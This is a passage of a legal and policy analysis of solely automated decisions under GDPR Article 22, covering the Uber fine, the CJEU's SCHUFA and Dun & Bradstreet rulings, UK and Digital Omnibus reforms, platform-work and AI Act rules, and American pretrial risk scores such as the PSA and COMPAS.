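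The judgments also show how much can depend on the word "solely". In the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) notes that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about a system's logic to decisions covered by Article 22. Metikoš finds the limit understandable, given how badly the provision is drafted, but objects that people also need an explanation when a person makes the final decision and an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. Austria's data-protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's approach, a company that adds a real reviewer may no longer have to explain the software the reviewer relies on.

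#### The fine of August 2026

Uber later received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so, unlike the appeal court in 2023, it did not have to judge the quality of a human review.

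Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed.

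### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights or legal status. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, granting or refusing a statutory benefit such as housing benefit, and refusing to admit someone to a country. These cases are fairly easy to recognise. Most disputes concern decisions that harm a person without changing their legal position. For instance, a bank that refuses a loan usually takes away nothing the applicant was entitled to.

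The effect of such decisions has to be "similarly" significant, meaning comparable in weight to a legal effect. Under the 2017 draft guidance, the effect had to be more than trivial and important enough to be worthy of attention, according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The final version suggests considering whether the decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The Working Party admitted that the threshold is hard to define precisely.

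Article 22 can also apply to decisions with favourable effects. The ICO says it may cover a computer's decision to offer someone a job or approve a mortgage. On the ICO's reading, a bank that lets software approve loans and sends every doubtful case to a loan officer still has to justify the automatic approvals.

#### Credit and hiring

Credit is the clearest example because Recital 71 names it, and the CJEU readily found that a score that usually leads to a refusal significantly affects the applicant. The Working Party also considers cuts to existing credit, such as when a card company lowers a customer's limit because of how other people in the same area who shop at the same stores have behaved, though the customer may have repaid every bill on time.

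Nobody has set a minimum amount for a refusal of credit to count as significant. Refusing a mortgage plainly does, and refusing the Finnish customer credit for building materials probably did too. Article 22 less clearly applies when an online shop automatically refuses to let someone pay for a €40 pair of shoes in instalments, since the customer can pay at once or shop elsewhere. But a customer without savings may have to go without the shoes, and the Working Party accepts that processing with little impact on most people can significantly affect vulnerable people.

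Recital 71 also mentions recruitment, and the Working Party's examples of significant effects include decisions that deny someone a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage. Rejection counts as significant even if most rejected applicants would not have got the job. Otherwise, Article 22 would not cover a filter whenever applicants far outnumbered posts, which is when employers are most likely to use one.

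#### Dismissal and work

Dismissal can satisfy both parts of the test. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that closing a driver's account had legal consequences, because Uber ended its contract with the driver, and that it also affected the driver considerably, because the driver could no longer work through the app. The 2026 fine suggests that a temporary loss of work can also qualify. The CNIL reasoned that blocked drivers can no longer make trips or earn money, and this applied to temporary blocks too. Uber argued that suspensions were usually brief. The Working Party treats a prolonged effect as a sign of significance but does not require one, and a few days without work may be serious for somebody who lives on each week's fares.

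Smaller decisions at work are harder to classify. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not significantly affect drivers. The appeal court disagreed in 2023. Losing a single ride has a trivial effect on a driver, so the appeal court's position makes sense only if one considers the system's effect on earnings over time. The AEPD borrows a similar example from the ICO, in which a factory monitors a worker's productivity and automatically sets the pay for each shift. In that example, each decision directly and visibly affects the worker's income.

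#### Advertising

Article 22 usually does not cover advertising. The Working Party's example is an online fashion shop that shows its advertisements to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes. These women can ignore the advertisements and would lose very little by not seeing them.

The law firm Mintz (2017) warned that the draft guidance did not support some advertising companies' conclusion that the requirement of a legal effect gave them broad freedom. The Working Party thinks advertising can have a significant effect, depending on how intrusively a company tracks people, what those people expect, how it delivers the advertisements and whether it exploits known weaknesses. It gives the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, accepts the offers and falls further into debt. It also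 mentions software that sets a different price for each person, if the price is so high that it effectively bars someone from buying.

The loan example is persuasive about the harm, but it is hard to fit under Article 22. The article concerns a decision, and software that chooses advertisements makes thousands of small ones about the same person, none of which is significant alone. The harm also depends partly on the debtor's choice to borrow. One can answer that the company made one decision, to put this person in a group it regards as likely to accept expensive loans, and that every advertisement followed from it. The appeal court and the CJEU took a similar approach when they looked at an earlier step in ride matching and credit scoring respectively, but neither case was about advertising.

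Advertisements for jobs and flats raise a similar difficulty. If the software never shows someone a vacancy, that person may lose a real opportunity, and recruitment is one of the law's examples of a significant effect. Yet the person has not applied for anything and will probably never find out. PPC Land draws the boundary at whether a system's output has consequences for a person, so choosing which advertisement to show generally falls outside Article 22, while suspending an account or screening people for eligibility may fall within it. This test works for the fashion shop, but it does not settle the case of the hidden vacancy, where the choice of advertisement may itself have consequences for a person.

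### One loan refusal in three versions

Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her €10,000. The bank's policy is to refuse applicants who score below 600. She scores 580, and the bank refuses her. The refusal affects her significantly in each of the following versions, so whether Article 22 applies depends on what counts as the decision and whether a human took a real part in it.

In the first version, the bank calculates the score itself, and the clerk named on the letter sends out whatever the software produces without opening the file. Article 22 covers this refusal. Even if the clerk has formal authority to approve the loan, she had no actual influence on the result, which is the test in the Working Party's guidelines. This is hard to prove because a careful clerk's letter would look the same. After the Uber judgment, the applicant can at least argue that the bank must show what the clerk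 did in her case, not just produce its manual.

In the second version, the bank again calculates the score, but the clerk reads each file, asks for missing documents and approves 8 of every 100 applicants whom the software would have refused. The applicant's refusal is probably outside Article 22, even though the clerk agreed with the software. A review can be meaningful when the reviewer agrees with the score, and a reviewer who never agreed with a reasonably good score would be doing the job badly.

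Small changes could alter that result. If the clerk normally reads the files but skipped this one, nobody assessed her application, and the decision about her was solely automated even if the clerk read the other 99. If the clerk overruled the software only once in 1,000 cases, a court might suspect that the review was symbolic, though a low rate could also mean that the software was rarely wrong. No official guidance sets a minimum rate. The bank's position would also be weaker if clerks had to justify every approval to a manager but could refuse without giving a reason, because the AEPD would doubt their independence.

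In the third version, an outside agency supplies the score and the bank follows it in nearly every case. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the agency's score is itself the automated decision. The bank's refusal may be a second one if nobody there really considers the application, but the CJEU did not need to settle that. It becomes less certain that the judgment applies as the bank departs from the score more often. The score plainly has a determining role if the bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but probably not if it refuses 70, although the bank might still be said to draw strongly on it.

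Suppose the bank in the third version employs the careful clerk from the second, who reads every file and overrules 8 low scores in 100. The bank would then refuse 92% of applicants with low scores, which might well count as "almost all cases". The agency's score would then fall under Article 22, while an identical score calculated by the bank probably would not. The CJEU's concern about circumvention explains part of the difference, since an applicant can ask the bank about a score it calculated itself but not about the agency's. Applying Article 22 to the agency's score also means that the applicant may have a claim only against the agency, whose staff can correct her score but cannot lend her the money.

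## What Article 22 permits and what it gives the person

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lifts the restriction on fully automated decisions, such as a loan refusal made by software alone, if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, software may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Recital 71 adds that these decisions should not concern children, though the article itself does not mention them.

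### Contracts

The contract exception applies to existing contracts and to those that the person wants to enter, but only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. A bank has to find out whether an applicant can repay, but software is only one way of doing so. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party told companies to read "necessary" narrowly, so that automation does not qualify if another effective and less intrusive method exists. It gave the example of an employer who advertises one job and receives tens of thousands of applications. This case might qualify because staff could not read them all, and the employer may need software to remove the irrelevant ones.

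The CJEU has interpreted the word "necessary" strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable for a purpose integral to the contract. By that standard, a bank that employs loan officers could hardly rely on the exception. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute at any hour has a better case. But the lender chose to make that promise, and if such a promise is enough, any company can make automation necessary by advertising speed.

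Credit agencies have a further problem because, under the SCHUFA judgment, an agency's score can itself be the automated decision, yet the applicant's contract is with the bank. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", so an agency might be able to rely on the bank's contract. The agency would still have to show that the score was necessary for that contract.

### Authorising laws

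Germany had legislated under the exception for decisions authorised by law by the time the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and France followed in June. Huq was therefore wrong to write in 2020 that no member state had yet done so.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers settle claims automatically if the customer gets everything they asked for or if the software applies a binding scale of fees for medical treatment. Suppose a patient submits a doctor's bill for €900 and the software, following the scale, pays €700. By the time the insurer announces the shortfall, it must tell the patient that they have the right to have a human review the claim, to give their side and to contest the result.

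German tax offices can also issue assessments without any official taking part, under a reform that took effect in 2017. A taxpayer can opt out without objecting or making an argument by writing something in the free-text field of the tax return, because the statute treats an entry there as a reason for a person to handle the case.

France's act of 2018 allows public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, on several conditions. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, and the authority must disclose in the decision that an algorithm produced it. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. If the person appeals to the authority, software alone may not decide the appeal. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these provisions in June 2018 but excluded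 algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. In 2022, the CJEU imposed much the same limit on the screening of air passengers.

Article 22 expressly requires human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or on consent. For decisions authorised by law, it leaves the safeguards largely to the legislature, requiring only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. In the SCHUFA judgment, however, the CJEU held that suitable measures include at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision.

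### Explicit consent

In the 1990s the Commission refused to include an exception for consent, reasoning that a job-seeker cannot easily say no to an employer. The GDPR includes the exception, but consent must be freely given and the person can withdraw it at any time. If a bank tells an applicant to accept an automated decision or go without the loan, her consent is probably not free. The bank therefore has to offer a human decision to anyone who declines the automated one, so the exception in effect lets applicants choose between the two.

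It is unclear how equal the automated and human procedures must be. If the software takes three minutes and the loan officer takes three weeks, nearly everyone will consent to the automated decision. An applicant who must pay a deposit by Friday has little choice, though few would call the delay coercion.

### What the person can demand

When a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The intervention must come "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer works for the company and may be the person who chose the cut-off score. The article does not require the reviewer to consider new evidence or to give reasons for confirming a refusal, and it does not suspend the decision during the review.

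Article 12 of the GDPR gives a company one month to tell people what it has done about a request under Article 22. If the request is complex, the company can take two more months, by which time a reply is of little use to someone buying a house.

The Working Party tried to fill the gaps with guidelines, which do not bind courts. It expected the reviewer to consider anything new that the person supplied. It also recommended, as good practice, that companies send the decision with a link to an appeals process, a timetable and a named contact.

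Britain wrote such details into law in its Data Protection Act 2018, while it was still a member state. A body that made an automated decision authorised by law had to notify the person in writing. The person then had a month to ask the body to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated. The body had to consider any relevant information the person supplied and report the outcome in writing. The act is a third counterexample to Huq's statement.

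Even a careful review may leave the decision unchanged. The woman who scored 580 when her bank required 600 can show the reviewer that the score missed her recent pay rise, and a conscientious reviewer will take the rise into account. But Article 22 does not oblige the bank to lend to her. It entitles her to have somebody consider her objection, and her chances of success depend on whether she knows what to object to.

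### The explanation needed to contest a decision

The CJEU considered what people must be told about automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that rated CK as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved, and a federal court found that the company had failed to do so. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, refused because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK sued, and a Viennese court asked the CJEU how much the company had to disclose.

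The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision-making worked and what result it reached. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It cannot satisfy this duty by handing over an algorithm or other complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

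The bank in the earlier example might therefore tell the applicant that she would have reached 600 if she had earned €200 more a month, or if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She then knows which facts to check and correct, but not whether length of residence is a sensible predictor of repayment, which she might also want to dispute.

Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A national rule that denies access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret is incompatible with the GDPR, and Austria had a rule of roughly this kind.

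The judgment largely ended the scholarly dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, at least for decisions covered by Article 22. The court based the right on Article 15, which gives people access to their data, and reasoned that its purpose is to help them use their Article 22 rights to express a view and contest a decision. They cannot usefully do either without knowing how the decision was made.

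### A ban or a right that people must invoke

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this bans such decisions or only lets a person object to them.

There are good textual arguments for reading Article 22 either as a right that people must invoke or as a ban. The article is worded as a right, like the GDPR's provisions on access and erasure, which people get only if they ask. EU legislators also wrote an explicit ban into Article 11 of the police directive, adopted the same day, so they could have written one here if they had wanted to. But the exception for explicit consent makes little sense if people must invoke the right, because companies would never need explicit consent to let software decide about someone who hadn't objected.

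The answer matters most for people who never complain. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a year, no exception applies, and 50 of the applicants demand a human decision. If Article 22 is a right that people must invoke, the lender has to deal with 50 cases. If it is a ban, all 10,000 refusals are unlawful, and a regulator can fine the lender without waiting for a complaint. Under a ban, a company must also find a valid exception before it switches the software on. That burden helps explain why the industry-backed Centre for Information Policy Leadership argued that Article 22 is a right to be invoked.

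The case for a ban is also stronger in practice, because people like the Finnish borrower often learn about the software only after being refused. The CJEU settled the question in favour of a ban in its SCHUFA judgment, but two legislatures have since begun rewriting the law.

### Britain's new rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

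Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' old interpretation into the statute but does not settle what makes involvement meaningful. The only factor the statute names is how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to require more of reviewers or to declare that a quick glance is enough.

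The greater change is that companies can now let software make most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate interest, and decisions that use sensitive data remain under a restriction much like the old one. The act also bars companies from basing solely automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new category of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

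In return, the company must inform people about the decisions it has made, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The express duty to inform is an addition to the familiar safeguards. Britain has moved from a ban with exceptions to a system of human review. A British bank can lawfully use software to refuse 10,000 people, as long as it tells them all and has someone available to review the decisions for the 50 who ask.

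Human involvement therefore now affects whether a British company owes these safeguards more than whether it may automate. The ICO, the British regulator, advises identifying the step that actually settles the outcome, which still helps determine whether the safeguards apply. A company gains less than before by adding a token reviewer, because automation is usually lawful anyway, but it might still hope to avoid explaining its decisions and answering appeals.

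### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws to reduce the burden on business. It proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leaving the safeguards unchanged.

The new opening would have provided that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The Commission also wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the accompanying Recital 38, a company could use software even if a human could also make the decision, but if several automated solutions were equally effective, it should choose the least intrusive one.

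Critics objected to both changes. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, treated the existing article as a general ban that the Commission wanted to abandon. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, insisted that fully automated decisions about contracts should be lawful only where necessary.

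The Commission's added phrase matters more than its new opening, because the phrase would have changed the outcome of actual cases. With the new opening, the rule would no longer have mentioned a right, but it would still have been a ban in substance, since it permitted automated decisions only under three conditions. At present, a bank has to show that it needs software to make the decision. Under the added phrase, it might only have to show that it needs a decision, which is true of every loan. The contract exception would then cover nearly all automated lending and hiring. The requirement to choose the less intrusive solution would hardly help, because on its face it compares software only with other software, not with a loan officer.

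#### The Council's drafts

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation, began revising the proposal in early 2026. Its first draft, in February, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). That month the EU's data-protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the package, and the Council's presidency considered the opinion when it prepared a second draft.

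The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an explanatory note from April 2026, reports that several governments asked to keep Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions and as a right of the individual. The presidency agreed, but it kept the Commission's position on contracts in recital 38. Under that recital, when a company assesses whether an automated decision is necessary for a contract, "it should not be required" that only software could have made the decision.

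The Council of the EU's May text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, and keeps the three safeguards. The Council's June draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has essentially the same recital.

| Text | Starting point | May a company rely on a contract if a human could decide? |
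|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with three exceptions | Probably not, if a human decision would be effective |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Automation allowed only under the three exceptions | Yes, under the article itself |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | Yes, according to a recital |
| British act of 2025 | Automation generally allowed, except with sensitive data | It needs no such exception |

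Companies that wanted the change were disappointed. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that the Council's second draft was practically the same as the current Article 22. It also said it was unclear whether companies would have to count human decision-making among the equally effective alternatives, and warned that if they did, regulators might carry on as before. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) similarly complained that much of the reform across the whole package had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance.

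Those complaints underrate the recital. Recitals do not bind, and the CJEU does not let them override the articles they introduce, but a recital can explain a vague word like "necessary" without contradicting it. A court deciding whether a bank needs software would find a direct answer in recital 38 and little in the article to set against it. The Working Party's narrow reading is only guidance, and it would lose much of its force once the legislature had endorsed a different one. If the final law contains this recital, Article 22 will lose a good deal of its effect on contracts, even though its defenders will have preserved its form.

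A court could accept that software need not be the *only* possible means and still require the company to show why a human decision would not have worked well enough, as it might if it had received tens of thousands of job applications. On that view, the recital removes an impossible standard, since a human could in theory make almost any decision given enough time, but leaves the rest of the test in place.

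#### Access requests

The package could also affect the explanation that the CJEU guaranteed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because people obtain it through an access request. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse such requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then refuse or charge a rejected applicant who wants the explanation so they can sue. EDRi objected that access is a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling. The Council's May draft was much easier on applicants with a genuine grievance, because it required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

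#### The October agreement

The Council nearly agreed its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It reached agreement on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany's objections concerned cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, among other things.

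The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate the final law. A joint draft report by two parliamentary committees largely keeps safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee proposed earlier, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the negotiators finish, Article 22 remains in force, and the CJEU's interpretation of it as a ban still applies.

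### Platform workers

The general rule may become weaker, but the EU has made a stricter one for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent. It covers self-employed people as well as employees, so a driver does not first have to prove they are an employee.

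The directive would have made some of the Uber litigation much simpler. It specifically covers suspension, so even a short automatic block would break the rule, and Uber could not have defended its suspensions as brief. A platform that suspects fraud at night must have somebody on duty or let the driver keep working until the office opens. That is a serious objection to the rule where passengers may be in danger, and companies will probably employ a night shift in response.

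The directive also supplies many details missing from Article 22(3). A worker can demand an explanation of a decision that software took *or supported*, and can discuss it with a contact person with the competence and authority to do so. When a platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. It must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it cannot.

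Article 10 does not define how much the human must do, so reviewers could again simply approve whatever the system decides. But the directive requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, and to give them the training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects these employees from dismissal or other punishment for overriding them, which addresses the Spanish regulator's concern about reviewers' independence.

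### The AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and the assessment of claims to public benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. For most systems, this duty does not give the person affected a right to a human decision.

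Article 14 does come close to such a right for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from an organisation that based a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It therefore helps address Metikoš's objection to the Dutch rulings on Uber, that people also need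 an explanation when a human decides with crucial help from an algorithm.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The compromise text set new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

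Article 14 is among the postponed rules. It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too. It is in a later chapter with a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. A company asked for an explanation before December 2027 can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

Annex III also covers some tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending and some that help judges apply the law to the facts. A ban on solely automated decisions would not help a European defendant whose judge consulted a score like Eric Loomis's, but the defendant might be able to use Article 86 to find out what part the score played in the decision.

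## Risk scores in American bail and sentencing reform

American reformers brought risk scores into the courts because they distrusted the decisions people were making there. Different judges treated similar defendants differently, and freedom before trial often depended on money. The later demand for a human decision was partly a reaction against the scores.

### What reformers hoped to achieve

Money bail is a sum that a defendant puts up to leave jail before trial and can lose by failing to return to court. In California, each county's court publishes a list of standard amounts. In 2020, Los Angeles County required $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home, according to *Proposition 25* (2020), an official analysis for voters by the Legislative Analyst's Office. A defendant who can't afford the full amount can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically no more than 10% of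 the bail, or $2,000 for forgery. Defendants who can't afford the fee generally stay in jail.

Campaigners against money bail cited Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly Californian accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne. According to their argument in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, in the state's official voter guide, he waited in jail for nearly a year because he could not pay bail. Jail also puts pressure on people to plead guilty. Human Rights Watch's *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) reports that, in the California counties studied, 70% to 90% of people accused of misdemeanours and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date.

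Risk scores offered another way to choose whom to release before trial. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation, developed one of the first pretrial tools in the early 1960s, according to The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. By the late 2010s, many places had made such tools central to bail reform. Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* describes the aim as jailing fewer poor, low-risk defendants, particularly those from racial minorities.

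The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, was among the tools' main promoters. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the group recalled expecting the tools to be transparent and consistent "from day to day, courtroom to courtroom". It had also expected them to increase releases, because the data showed that the great majority of released defendants come back to court and stay out of trouble. A judge who remembers one defendant who absconded might be too cautious with the next twenty.

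Reformers had similar hopes for sentencing. A judge choosing between prison and probation often has to guess whether the offender will commit another crime, and a risk score is at least calculated the same way every time. The American Constitution Society (2018) published an analysis of two states' reforms, which used scores to try to keep low-risk offenders from being locked up. Slobogin (2023), a law professor, argues that well-tested scores could drastically reduce prison and jail populations without significantly increasing crime.

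### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now known as Arnold Ventures, developed and still supports. It estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again before trial, and to be arrested for a violent crime. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the project that maintains the tool, lists its nine factors:

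- the person's age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was already pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- court dates missed in the past two years
- court dates missed before that
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

Staff look these facts up in court and criminal records. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), they may not use anything the defendant tells them. Software then adds up the points. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error.

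Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by an association of defence lawyers, give him these points:

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged under 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
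| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

A year later, the same record would give him a 4 for new arrest, because he would have turned 23. If he had not missed the court date, his scores would be 3 and 4. Under the manual, staff count the missed date even if he says he was in hospital that day, but they can pass his explanation on to the judge.

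The report to the judge shows the result for each factor and keeps the three predictions separate. Each locality must write a policy, called a Release Conditions Matrix, that matches scores to conditions of release. One county might require a monthly telephone call from this man, and another might require weekly meetings and an electronic tag. Local officials, rather than the PSA, decide how much risk justifies which restriction. The judge can depart from the matrix, because APPR describes the scores as information to weigh with everything else, not as a replacement for judicial discretion.

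### New Jersey

New Jersey adopted the PSA as part of a reform that took effect in 2017 and largely replaced money bail. According to the New Jersey Judiciary, low-risk defendants who cannot afford bail are released under the monitoring of pretrial services officers. Arnold Ventures' *Public Safety Priorities in New Jersey* credits the reform with cutting the pretrial jail population by more than 40% while maintaining public safety.

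Arnold Ventures has an interest in the PSA's success, and its figure reflects the whole reform. A state that stops jailing people for lack of money will have fewer people in jail whether or not it calculates risk scores. The drop shows that New Jersey could manage with little money bail, but not how much the PSA contributed.

The state has published better evidence on the scores themselves. In 2026 the New Jersey Judiciary told legislators that more than 61% of released defendants with the highest score for new arrest had faced a new charge before trial. Just over 17% of released defendants with a violence flag had faced a new violent charge. As the judiciary pointed out, that rate is higher than for defendants without the flag. But on these figures, a judge who jailed everyone with a flag would jail about six people for every one who would have faced a violent charge. The figures also exclude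 defendants whom judges kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica changed the debate by publishing an analysis of COMPAS, the tool in Loomis's case. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide on pretrial release, and matched them with later criminal records. They could calculate error rates for 7,214 people, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

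| Group | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low score.

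Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the analysis, arguing that its scores were equally predictive for both groups because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. The bottom row of the table largely supports this claim. ProPublica also found that the scores ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with an accuracy of roughly 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

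ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they measured different things. ProPublica examined the scores of defendants who had not reoffended, while Northpointe examined how often defendants with a given score went on to reoffend. Black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate than white defendants, 51% against 39%, so scores that were equally predictive for both groups could still produce different error rates.

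*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. The mistake inflated the rearrest rates and the percentages in the bottom row, but hardly affected the error rates that made the story famous.

ProPublica's analysis is strong evidence that COMPAS's errors were distributed unequally, but ProPublica did not compare COMPAS with judges. A judge in Broward County working without scores might have made more or fewer mistakes about Black defendants, so the analysis does not show whether a county should replace the tool with a person.

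### Former supporters change their minds

Defence lawyers were among the early supporters of pretrial risk assessment tools. NAPD's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* reproduces a May 2017 statement in which five of their organisations endorsed tested tools, with safeguards. By March 2019, the *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* left local communities to decide whether to use the tools and warned that they did not address existing racial bias.

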